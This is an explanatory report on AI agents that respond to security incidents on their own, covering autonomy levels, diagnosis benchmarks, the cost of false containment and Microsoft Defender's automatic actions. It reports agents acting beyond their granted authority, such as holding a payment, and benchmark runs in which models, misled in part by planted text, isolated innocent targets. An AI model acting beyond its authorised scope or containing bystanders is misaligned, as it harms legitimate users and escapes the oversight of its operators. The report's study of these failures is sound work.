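# Autonomous AI Responders to Security Incidents: Containment, Cloud Resources and Transactions Without Human Approval

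## What an autonomous security responder is

An autonomous security responder is an AI agent that investigates security alerts and can carry out the response itself, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network, disabling an account, starting cloud machines or holding a payment. It takes over work that people do in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks, investigate alerts and respond to them.

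A SOC works from telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity. Detection tools search the telemetry for known attack patterns or departures from normal use, and raise alerts. An alert does not confirm an attack, since a login from an unfamiliar country may come from a thief or an employee on holiday. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey by the training organisation SANS, Crowley (2026) reports that the most common trigger for a SOC team's work was an alert from endpoint security (software on laptops and servers that watches for malicious behaviour), at 86%. Automated alerts from the SIEM, the central system that collects logs and runs detection rules over them, followed at 78%, and reports from users at 77%.

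In triage, a junior or "tier-one" analyst normally opens each alert, gathers context and either closes it or passes it up. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that large companies receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up. There is no firm figure for the share of alerts that are never reviewed. A Prophet Security survey, cited in Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), puts it at 28%, while a Dropzone AI survey, cited in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, puts it at 55%. Both companies sell AI for triage, so both have a reason to favor a high figure.

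### Playbooks and agents

Automatic response is older than AI agents. Security operations centers (SOCs) have long used SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software to run playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps written in advance. A simple playbook might disable an account and open a ticket if the account logs in from two countries within an hour. It can lock someone out at two in the morning without a person involved, but an engineer chose that step months earlier, and anyone can read the playbook and list everything it will ever do. In TechTarget's *How DXC Technology uses agentic AI in the SOC*, Mike Baker, security chief of the IT services company DXC Technology, says that a SOAR product does the same thing every time and that AI will not, which he finds "kind of scary".

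An AI agent replaces the playbook's fixed sequence with a large language model. On its own, the model takes a prompt and returns a response. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes an agent as a model running in a loop in which the system observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result before selecting the next. An engineer can read the list of tools the agent has, but can't know beforehand when the agent will use them, in what order, or on whom.

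### The responder's cycle

The cycle starts with activation, when a detection tool sends the agent an alert as its first input, whereas a chatbot starts with an analyst's question. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI told ITPro that most AI in British and European SOCs is still human-driven like the chatbot, and works only while somebody is on shift to ask it questions.

The responder then analyzes the activity through a series of queries, using each answer to choose the next. The queries might check whether the user has signed in from the same place before, which machine held the session, and what else the account touched. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), an article from the vendors' side of the market, gives a small example from the company Invisible Technologies. An agent found suspicious activity on one of the company's machine accounts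 (accounts used by software rather than people) at the cloud provider AWS. It traced the activity to a residential internet address, and the address to a shared workspace where employees sat. The explanation was harmless, and the team could confirm it quickly.

The responder then proposes or executes an action. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, separates read-only tools, which query and retrieve, from write-capable tools, which change something. It also separates the ability to draft a change from the ability to apply it. A responder can analyze an incident with read-only tools, but it needs a write-capable tool to carry out a response action, meaning any change it makes to systems, accounts, cloud resources or money because of an incident.

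Response actions come in three classes. Containment limits an attack by isolating machines, blocking traffic or disabling accounts. Vendors usually mean containment when they say "response". NTT DATA's *Cyberdefense built for the AI era* (2026), for example, lists blocking malicious addresses, disabling compromised accounts and quarantining endpoints, all within approval thresholds that the customer sets beforehand. Cloud changes create, alter or delete computing resources that the company rents, so they show up on a bill. Transactions start, hold or stop a payment, which is normally the finance department's job. Crowley's list of twenty SOC activities, from triage to remediation, does not include payments. The division between security and finance work is becoming less clear in places, though, and the security team at Invisible Technologies covers fraud detection as well as corporate security.

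### An incident at 02:10

An invented incident involves all three classes. At 02:10, someone uses a stolen session to access a finance employee's account. A session keeps a user logged in after the password check, so a thief who copies its token can get in without entering the password. A detection tool raises an alert about the unfamiliar connection, which activates the responder. After running a series of queries, the responder concludes that an attacker controls the account.

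The responder isolates the employee's laptop and disables the account. It copies a disk to a new cloud machine for investigators to examine later, and adds server capacity to absorb a rise in traffic that it attributes to the attack. It then holds a supplier payment that the account had queued for the morning.

The actions on the laptop and the account are containment, copying the disk and adding capacity are cloud changes, and holding the payment is a transaction. All five actions depend on the same diagnosis. If the employee was just working late from a hotel, the company has locked out a legitimate user (false containment), rented machines it didn't need, and delayed a supplier's payment.

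### Unprompted, unsupervised, unauthorised

People say such an agent acts "without prompts", a phrase that conflates three different things. An action is unprompted if an event such as an alert, rather than a person's request, triggered it. It is unsupervised if nobody approved that particular action beforehand. It is unauthorised if it exceeds the authority the organisation gave the responder, whether or not anyone was watching.

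All five actions at 02:10 are unprompted. An action is unsupervised if no analyst agreed to it before it happened, and unauthorised if the company had not allowed it in advance. If the company had allowed the responder to isolate laptops and disable accounts but never to touch payments, holding the payment is unauthorised even if the night analyst is watching. When an analyst tells an agent to clean up a machine, the agent has been prompted, but every command it then runs may still be unsupervised.

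When an agent exceeds its defined scope, human approval makes the action supervised, but makes it authorised only if the approver has the power to widen that scope. A night-shift analyst may well have no such power over payments. A log entry makes the action neither supervised nor authorised. In a survey about AI agents in general by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 38% of organisations said they require human approval when an agent exceeds its scope, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically, The Paypers reports.

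### Four steps of autonomy

Supervision comes in degrees, and a scale of four steps covers most of what companies do. Take the isolation of the laptop:

1. *Suggests.* The responder recommends isolating the laptop, and a person does it.
2. *Acts after approval.* The responder prepares the isolation and carries it out once a person agrees.
3. *Acts unless vetoed.* The responder announces the isolation, waits for a set time, and goes ahead if nobody objects.
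4. *Acts and reports.* The responder isolates the laptop at once and informs the SOC afterwards.

"Acts unless vetoed" counts as unsupervised, just as "acts and reports" does, since silence is not approval. The veto is only as useful as the people available to use it. With a five-minute window at 02:10 and one analyst busy on another case, "acts unless vetoed" is in practice "acts and reports". The weakness of "acts after approval" is delay, because the thief keeps the session until somebody answers the phone, and attackers can do a lot in that time.

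The scale applies to a single action or a class of actions, not to the whole responder, so most products have no single level of autonomy. A company could sensibly let the same agent isolate laptops at the "acts and reports" level, disable accounts at the "acts unless vetoed" level, and only make suggestions about payments.

Bilal and colleagues give a more formal version. They write level $k$ of autonomy as

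$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

where $T_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of read-only tools the agent may use, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ the set of write-capable tools, and $G_k$ the set of gates it cannot bypass: policy checks, approvals, staged rollouts, rollback. Two responders with identical tools are therefore at different levels if one of them has to wait for an approval. Bilal and colleagues then asked whether the evidence of safe operation grows along with the authority, and found that it does not. It is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis and becomes much less complete as systems approach changing things by themselves. Nie and colleagues come to a similar view of security agents in particular: researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

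### What organisations run in late 2026

According to the vendor-side article in Help Net Security, most teams start by having an agent make recommendations, which an analyst reviews and approves. They gradually let it act alone, within boundaries they define, as it builds a record of accurate conclusions on the kinds of alerts that take up most of the analysts' time.

DXC's own SOC is one of the more fully described deployments. The company has more than a million devices to protect and runs agents from a start-up called 7AI. It also sells the service, so the figures that follow are claims by a seller or its supplier. DXC (2025) launched the service with the promise of "fully autonomous AI agents" in its managed security operations. By the time of the TechTarget interview, Baker said, agents covered all of the company's monitoring tools and tier-one work, acknowledged tickets 68 to 70% faster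 and triaged them 77 to 80% faster. He had assigned half of the tier-one team to check the agents' conclusions, and he expected some human validation to remain permanently. 7AI's *One of the world's largest, most successful agentic security deployments* also reports an 80% cut in tier-one analyst time and 95 to 99% fewer tickets for people to review. *DXC's AI Reset* (Kovar, 2026) reports that DXC's chief executive, Raul Fernandez, told financial analysts that the mean time to detect an intrusion had fallen from about 21 minutes to about six seconds.

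The newest account, DXC's *We went first* (2026), reports that 99% of alerts were automated, investigation time fell by 67.5%, "remediation accuracy" was above 95%, and more than 225,000 analyst hours were saved. The last figure looks odd because a year earlier DXC had credited 7AI's platform with saving "security teams" 224,000 hours during 2025, without suggesting that all of them were DXC's. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it's hard to treat the figure as a measurement of DXC's SOC without knowing how it was calculated.

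More importantly for autonomy, nearly all these numbers measure investigation rather than action. DXC describes agents that investigate alerts in parallel, correlate evidence and give analysts their findings. It does not define remediation accuracy or state how often an agent changes anything without a person's approval. If DXC's published account is accurate, its agents can triage unprompted at very large scale, but the account gives no grounds for rating their containment above "acts after approval".

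The closest to an independent source on how many organisations use higher levels of autonomy is *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), with 536 responses. In the survey, 78% of organisations use AI in security, and 7% of those users call their deployment "fully autonomous", with very little oversight. Automated incident response is among the uses for 39%, and 37% would be confident in AI decisions on incident response with no human involved. However, Bromiley works for Prophet Security, and SANS counted only organisations that already use AI or plan to. The 7% could also understate how many let an agent act alone, because respondents put one label on their whole deployment. A company that chose "mature production" might still let an agent quarantine laptops at night.

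Darktrace, which sells security products that act by themselves, reports in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 14% of security professionals have AI that can act independently in their SOC, including some remediation. Another 70% have AI that acts with human approval, and 13% have AI that only recommends. The start-up Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders and found a much higher share with independent AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 30% of teams let agents act with "high or full autonomy", 23% let them act within defined boundaries, and 47% have people execute or pre-approve the actions.

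Much of the gap between 14% and 30% probably comes from wording. An agent that closes false alarms unattended has "high autonomy" in the ordinary sense, even if it never contains a threat. None of these percentages distinguishes between quarantining a laptop, renting a server and holding a payment. The results also depend on who answers. Strike48 polled leaders. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said that AI acts independently in their SOC, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who work with the alerts themselves.

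## How a responder diagnoses an incident and chooses an action

The 02:10 alert shows only that someone logged in to the finance employee's account over an unfamiliar connection. Before isolating a laptop, the responder has to work out what happened and choose isolation over several other actions.

### From alert to ranked actions

The responder starts by gathering telemetry about the account and the machine. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a design that converts alerts from different tools into one format, then adds what the company already knows: the user's role and privileges, how critical the target server is, and whether the user has connected to it before.

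The responder next forms two hypotheses about the connection: the session was stolen, or the employee is working from a hotel. If the employee is travelling, the laptop should be reporting from the hotel's network. If a thief copied the session token, the laptop is probably still at home while the session runs somewhere else. One query about the laptop's location is therefore more useful than ten about the account's past logins. Bilal and colleagues give a similar walk-through for an on-call agent, which should issue a small number of "discriminating" queries before it proposes anything.

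As the responder gathers evidence, it updates its estimate of what the attacker controls. For example, it may judge that the attacker almost certainly controls an employee's account and possibly their laptop, but not know whether the attacker also controls a queued supplier payment. This estimate can go out of date while the responder is still reading the evidence, because the attacker keeps acting.

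The responder then lists candidate actions (end the session, disable the account, isolate the laptop, hold the payment, keep watching) and ranks them. Unlike a playbook's author, it does this during the incident, so the ranking rule matters a lot.

### The formal version

The standard model for this kind of choice is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes someone who must act repeatedly in a world whose true state they can't see. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, set up incident response this way, with these elements:

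- The state $s_t$ is six yes-or-no facts at step $t$: whether the defender has contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored service.
- The observation $o_t$ is the text of the logs and alerts, which is all the defender sees.
- The action $a_t$ is a response step, such as disconnecting a server.
- The transition rule $P_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state and observation. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the attacker's tactics, which the defender has to guess.
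- The cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ is the time the action takes.

The aim is a policy, meaning a rule from past observations and actions to the next action, that minimises total recovery time

$$J(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} c(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\tau$ is the step at which all six facts have become "yes".

In the textbook treatment the defender carries a belief $b_t(s)$, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each action and observation by Bayes' rule:

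$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_{s} P_\theta(s', o_{t+1} \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

Six yes-or-no facts allow only 64 states, so this is easy to calculate if the probabilities are known. They usually aren't, and a state that also recorded which of a thousand machines the attacker controls would have at least $2^{1000}$ possible values. Gao and colleagues instead have a language model read the history and write a single guess at the state. This makes the problem manageable, but "contained: yes" looks the same whether the evidence makes containment 95% likely or 55% likely.

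### Simulating the options

Gao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, on 50,000 incident descriptions paired with correct answers and worked reasoning. The model predicted all six facts correctly in 98% of 17,600 further examples.

At each step of an incident the model proposes three candidate actions. For each one it plays out three imagined recoveries, predicting the next state and choosing further actions until all six facts are "yes". The estimated cost of a candidate $a$ is the average over those $M = 3$ recoveries,

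$$Q(\hat{s}_t, a) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{(\hat{s}, \hat{a}) \in q^i} c(\hat{s}, \hat{a})$$

where $q^i$ is the $i$-th imagined recovery and the hats mark the model's guesses. The agent carries out the cheapest candidate. It also predicts which alerts should follow, and if the real ones differ markedly, GPT-5.2 picks a likelier attacker tactic from a set list and the planning starts again.

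On incidents from four public log collections, the agent recovered up to 23% faster than DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, with similar failure rates. Its performance dropped considerably when Gao and colleagues removed the training or the simulation. Removing the revision of tactics lowered performance less, perhaps because most incidents needed only about five actions.

"Faster" here means fewer units on a scoring scale rather than fewer minutes. Each action counted as one unit, GPT-5.2 added a unit for any action it judged superfluous, and a plan that never reached full recovery counted as 20. GPT-5.2 also helped one of the systems it was scoring, and the three rivals were 2025 models without the special training. The result is less impressive in real time, since planning five actions took about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

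The larger gap concerns harm to the business. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid unnecessary disruption, but the cost function counts only time. The simulation also assumes that an attack has happened, and each of the six facts can change only from "no" to "yes". Taking a healthy payroll server offline may waste a step, but it can't make the simulated situation worse. An agent that learns to plan in this simulation therefore has little incentive to avoid containing healthy systems.

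### Scoring harm to the business

AgentSOC does put business harm into the ranking. Its score for an action is

$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{containment} - 0.3 \times \text{business impact}$$

with both quantities between 0 and 1 and with weights that each company can adjust. Roy and Singh demonstrate it on a finance user whose workstation requests access to a database server that the user has never visited. The last column below reverses the weights to 0.3 and 0.7.

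| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score | Score, weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 | 0.171 |
| Disable the user | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 | 0.042 |
| Keep monitoring | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 | 0.045 |

With the weights reversed, disabling the user scores just below monitoring alone. With the original weights, even if the workstation were so important that isolating it had the maximum impact of 1, isolation would score 0.644 − 0.3 = 0.344. That is still well above monitoring, so no amount of business harm could make monitoring rank above isolation here. For such cases, AgentSOC relies on a separate policy check that sends plans with a high projected impact to an analyst.

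The ranking was based on a diagnosis in which GPT-4 offered three explanations: misused credentials (confidence 0.74), abuse of a login ticket (0.52) and a harmless misconfiguration (0.21). These scores add up to 1.47, so they are not probabilities of competing explanations. Software then compared each explanation with a map of the network and its privileges, and rejected the misconfiguration because the map showed no service or task associated with the user. This check is sensible if the map is current, but it would discard the true explanation if someone had recently set up a legitimate task and nobody had recorded it.

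The small proof of concept shows that the parts work together, but not much more. It used one demonstration incident, a sample of 5,000 login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory and an artificial network of 50 nodes, and it only rehearsed the response actions. The whole cycle took about half a second, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. Roy and Singh used simplified rules for business impact rather than live figures, and they did not measure how often the system picks the right action.

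### How often the diagnosis is right

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) provides the measurement closest to a security operations center's own work. Its 57 tables of logs come from eight multi-step attacks staged in a fictional company's Microsoft cloud environment. Each of its 589 test questions gives an agent an alert and some context, and the agent must query the logs to find a particular fact, such as the identifier of a compromised account. A correct answer scores 1, and an answer that contains only an intermediate clue scores a fraction.

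Claude Opus 4.5 came first with an average of 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.487. GPT-4o scored 0.293. These averages include partial credit, so the best model answered at most 61% of the questions correctly. The published results include no model released in 2026, so they probably understate what current models can do.

Wu and colleagues also removed the alert tables, leaving GPT-4o with only raw logs, and its score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. When they gave it only the alerts, its score rose to 0.459. Part of that rise is an artefact, because they built the questions from the alerts. Still, the results suggest that a responder depends heavily on the detection tools that triggered it, and that it will do worse when those tools miss most of an attacker's activity.

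There is more evidence on faults in cloud systems, where the task is root-cause analysis, which means tracing a failure from its symptoms to the component that started it. The agent reads the same kinds of telemetry as a security responder, but no attacker is trying to hide from it. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 335 incidents in the OpenRCA benchmark. A fully correct answer had to identify the component, the time and the reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 12.5% of incidents, GPT-5 mini in 8.4%, GPT-OSS 120B in 6.9%, Solar Pro 2 in 5.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3.9%.

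Kim and colleagues used an AI model to help identify what went wrong in each of the 1,675 runs. In 71% of runs the agent interpreted the data in a way the values didn't support. In 64% it skipped a relevant component or measurement, and in 40% it mistook a symptom for the cause. Some runs had several of these faults. Warning the agent about these mistakes in its prompt barely helped, because it acknowledged the warnings but still misread the data. Changing the system's structure worked better. The benchmark's agent has one part that reasons and another that writes and runs code, and they exchange only short summaries. Letting them share the code and its full output cut communication failures by up to 15 percentage points.

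Kim and colleagues attribute the misreadings to the shared agent design because they were common in all five models. That's plausible, but the models were also tested on the same incidents, which could also explain the pattern. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* argues that the benchmark's evidence often leaves the labelled cause ambiguous. Traversal is a vendor in this market, but if it's right, some answers were marked as failures only because they disagreed with a debatable label.

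Newer models have scored higher, but on a different test. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of its site-reliability scenarios (keeping online services running) and 25.2% of its security-compliance ones. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) turned the reliability part into a diagnosis test of 59 tasks, each a snapshot of a failure in Kubernetes, the software that runs many companies' cloud applications. At the launch in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% and GPT-5.5 had 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns of any model, about 13 per task, but is not in the top three.

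An agent that misses any true root cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that were right, so naming one true cause and one false one scores 50%. The score therefore penalises naming false causes, which would lead an agent allowed to act to contain the wrong components. Longer investigations didn't prevent this mistake. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM, models that over-investigated tended to add accompanying symptoms to the list of causes.

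An agent can also reach the correct answer through a poor investigation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) documents cases in which an agent named the right component and cause without collecting the evidence needed to establish them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which ran six models through 48,000 simulated failures, identifies 16 recurring reasoning failures and finds that some of them predict whether the final answer will be correct. If this is also true of security incidents, a company could check the agent's reasoning for those failures before the action runs.

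### Why most flags are false

In nearly all of these benchmarks, the agent investigates a real problem with a cause to find. Most alerts in a SOC have no real incident behind them, so an agent's accuracy on the benchmarks can't be assumed to hold there.

Take 10,000 alerts of which 10 are real attacks, and a detector that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 9.9 real attacks and 99.9 harmless events, about 110 in all. The chance that a flagged alert is real is

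$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9.9}{109.8} \approx 9\%$$

Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would hardly change the share of flags that are real. Lowering the false-flag rate would change it much more. That rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half the flags to be real, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten.

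The responder's other option is to gather more evidence. If it applies a second check that is as accurate as the detector and makes independent mistakes, about 91% of the alerts that pass both are real. Independence is hard to get, though, since a model that rereads the same log tends to repeat its misreading. In Kim and colleagues' runs, agents relied on a single type of telemetry 27% of the time and failed to check a finding against another source 19% of the time.

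Real attacks are rarer in some SOCs than in others, and good field figures are scarce. Roy and Singh cite earlier research in which more than 70% of alerts were false positives or low-priority events. If the other 30% were all attacks, about 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. That result isn't reassuring, because the 70% figure is second-hand and some of the remaining alerts may not have been attacks.

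AgentSOC's score does not include the probability that the attack is real. If it counted containment only in the 9% of cases where the attack is real, isolating the workstation would score 0.013 and monitoring 0.009. The system would still isolate, and would cut off about ten healthy machines for every compromised one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the company can reconnect the healthy ones, which also affects the threshold for acting without approval.

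Few tests measure how well agents recognise that nothing is wrong. Cribl, a software vendor, included deliberately harmless scenarios in its benchmark of 14 models. Gao and colleagues offer an indirect hint, since their model was noticeably worse at predicting alerts during normal activity than during the common types of attack. They attribute this to false alarms having no pattern to learn.

### Right diagnosis, wrong action

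A responder that has correctly identified a real attack can still act against the wrong targets. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests for this in simulated incidents where an attacker moves from a phishing email to stolen credentials and then towards data theft. The agent has 15 steps in which it can read logs and emails, isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user. Some of the evidence contains text planted to mislead it.

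All four models identified the true threat whenever they acted, but they also hit innocent targets in a large share of the 40 incidents each faced. The table's third column is the second divided by the first.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a false containment | False containment, where the model acted | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
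| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Sonnet 4.5 harmed fewer bystanders than GPT-5.2 mainly because it acted less often. When it did act, it made a wrong containment in 18 of 25 incidents, compared with 33 of 40 for GPT-5.2, and with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. Barnes interprets the results as a difference in restraint, with Sonnet partly calibrated and GPT-5.2 not at all, but the third column makes that look too generous to Sonnet. Sonnet's inaction also had a downside, since every one of these incidents had a real attacker, though the benchmark's scoring doesn't penalise a missed containment.

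In a typical bad run, the agent contained the real threat but also something else. Per incident, the models took a little over four wrong containment actions for every ten right ones. Only 38 to 54% of containment actions came after the agent had looked up trustworthy evidence about that target. This is a small simulation by a single author, with models from late 2025, but it tests identifying the attack separately from choosing what to contain, which the diagnosis benchmarks don't do.

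A responder can diagnose a threat correctly and still act on the wrong target. After concluding that a thief controls an account, it must still identify which machine to isolate. At 02:10, the responder might look up the laptop listed for the finance employee and isolate one that the employee returned last month and a colleague now uses.

Gao and colleagues describe how, in long investigations, new findings crowd out earlier ones until a model loses track of what it has established. A responder may learn from its second query that the laptop is running the month-end accounts, but no longer consider this by its twelfth. Splitting the work between several agents can have the same effect if the agent that chooses the action receives only a summary that omits this detail.

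Some of the knowledge a responder needs is not in the telemetry. Logs can show that the account queued a supplier payment for the morning, but not that the supplier will release a shipment only once the money arrives. AgentSOC stores business facts about how critical each system is and what depends on it, and Roy and Singh note that the design depends on keeping these records current. A better diagnostic model would not help here unless someone in the finance department had recorded the supplier's condition where the responder could read it.

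## Isolating machines and disabling accounts

Once a responder has chosen a target, containing it is simple. To isolate a laptop through Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security software for laptops and servers, a program sends one web request with the machine's identifier, a comment and the type of isolation. Reconnecting the laptop can take much longer, depending on the company's network and which staff are available.

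### What each action does and breaks

An isolated machine loses every network connection except the one to its security service, so analysts can keep watching it. Its user can't reach email, shared files or the internet. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* also describes a "selective" isolation that leaves Outlook and Teams working, so the company can tell the user what is going on. Microsoft warns, however, that any exception weakens the isolation. Isolating a server can do much wider damage. If the server runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, isolating it also cuts off every virtual machine on it.

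Isolation works only on machines that run the security software. For an unmanaged machine, such as a visitor's laptop, Defender instead instructs all managed machines to block that machine's traffic. The instruction takes up to five minutes to reach them. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 machines at a time this way, because larger numbers can slow down the machines doing the blocking.

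Blocking a network address has a similar effect, but it can also cut off other machines, because another device may be using the address or it may belong to a router that connects a whole office. When an analyst contains a device by hand, Defender warns about both situations and lets the analyst decide. A responder acting alone would need an equivalent warning.

Ending a user's sessions logs the user out and cuts off anyone using a stolen session token. The legitimate user loses little except work in progress. That loss can matter, because Defender also kills every program running in the remote desktop connections it closes.

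Disabling an account blocks new logins to everything the account can open. Many companies keep accounts both in Active Directory on their own network and in Entra ID in Microsoft's cloud, and Defender disables a synchronised account in both. Microsoft explained in 2023 that an attacker who has taken over a domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory, can override the change. Microsoft also warns customers that their own scripts can undo it if they regularly check that all active employees have working accounts.

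Defender therefore has another action, user containment, in which each managed machine separately refuses the account's logins, file access and remote commands, regardless of the account's status in the directory. In August 2023, attackers in a medical research lab's network reset the password of a domain administrator account at about 4 a.m. The lab's machines blocked the account's file access, which stopped the attackers from exploring the network. The SOC still had to end the attackers' sessions on two servers and disable the account.

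Programs usually log in to cloud services with access keys rather than passwords, so revoking a stolen key locks out both the thief and every program that relies on it. An AWS administrator can reactivate a deactivated key but cannot recover a deleted one.

The table shows how to reverse each action. The time for isolation comes from a troubleshooting guide by the security company Red Canary, and the time for accounts comes from the documentation of Trend Micro, another security company. The other times are estimates.

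| Action | How to undo it | Usual time | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Release it from the console | A few minutes | The machine can't reach the security service |
| Block an address | Unblock it | Minutes | Some machines are offline and miss the change |
| End sessions | The user logs in again | About a minute | The responder has also reset the password |
| Disable an account | Enable it | A few minutes | Nobody with the right permissions is available |
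| Revoke a key | Reactivate it, or replace it if deleted | Minutes, or days for a replacement | Nobody knows which programs used the key |

Release from isolation is less dependable than the table suggests. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* explains that the software on the laptop always initiates the connection to Microsoft's service, so a release takes effect only when the laptop next checks in. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted connection to the office network) can't check in once isolated, and some proxy settings cause the same problem. The last resort is a script that works only on that one laptop and expires after three days. Someone has to copy it onto the laptop and run it as an administrator. Isolation is reversible, meaning the company can undo it fully within a known time and at a known cost, only if the company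 has tested the release on its own network.

### The case for speed

The main argument for unsupervised containment is that attackers spread before an analyst can respond. The usual measure of their speed is breakout time, the time between an attacker's first access and their move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reports that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest case took 27 seconds. It says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

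Twenty-nine minutes is enough for an analyst who is at the screen with nothing else to do, but it's not much for one who has to be woken up. The 27-second case is too fast for most automation as well, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether to remove the analyst.

Attacks on cloud accounts can move just as quickly. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an intruder who used AI to gain administrator rights on AWS in under 10 minutes. The intruder took over 19 separate identities, so disabling the first stolen account would have been enough only early in the attack.

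A longer intrusion, which the Israeli security company Sygnia investigated, shows what an attacker can do after gaining access. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports Sygnia's finding that a lone attacker needed 72 hours for work that would otherwise have taken weeks. The attacker obtained an AWS access key through a weakness in an internet-facing application, then used AI to run four jobs at once:

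- searching storage, databases and configuration for more passwords and keys
- creating new keys, new users and other ways back in
- copying data out of databases
- disrupting services to show the victim, whom the attacker meant to extort, what was possible

Sygnia's evidence that the attacker used AI is indirect. According to Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a short summary of the investigation, the evidence includes the attacker's scripts, structured reports and highly parallel activity. The attacker's techniques were familiar.

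The case offers only limited support for removing human approval. Seventy-two hours gives an analyst plenty of time to approve an action, and Sygnia says the attacker benefited from gaps in the victim's monitoring. An automated responder without access to the right logs would have missed the attack too. The parallel work is a better argument for automation, because revoking the first key achieves little once the attacker has made several others, and finding them all by hand is slow.

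Sygnia's recommended containment is also broad. It includes turning off remote VPN access until containment is complete and limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations, which could stop a lot of legitimate work. These measures are much like some of the attacker's disruption, which included blocking access to storage, reducing services to zero capacity and adding network rules that cut off traffic. If a responder did these things because of a false alert, the company would suffer some of the harm that the attacker intended.

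### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender, contains accounts and machines without waiting for approval. According to Microsoft, Defender first combines signals from laptops, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and finally contains them. Combining signals helps because a strange login or an odd email rule may be harmless alone, but the two together on one account are much more suspicious.

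The detection uses several kinds of machine learning, including graph models (which analyse connections, for example between users and machines), decision trees, neural networks and small language models. The system is largely machine-learned detection attached to a fixed set of actions, and as Microsoft describes it, no language model plans an investigation query by query. The system can disable or contain a user, block a machine or address, and, in a preview that began in May 2026, isolate a laptop. Microsoft is also previewing actions on accounts at AWS and at Okta, a company that manages logins.

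Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they don't trigger any action, so it can compare what they flag with what turned out to be an attack. It then gradually releases the detectors that meet its standard. Microsoft says containment has a confidence level of at least 99%, by which it means precision, the share of a detector's hits that are real attacks.

This is a demanding claim. In the earlier example of 10 real attacks among 10,000 alerts, the detector's precision was about 9%. To reach 99% while catching the same 9.9 attacks, it could wrongly flag only $x$ harmless alerts, where

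$$\frac{9.9}{9.9 + x} = 0.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.1$$

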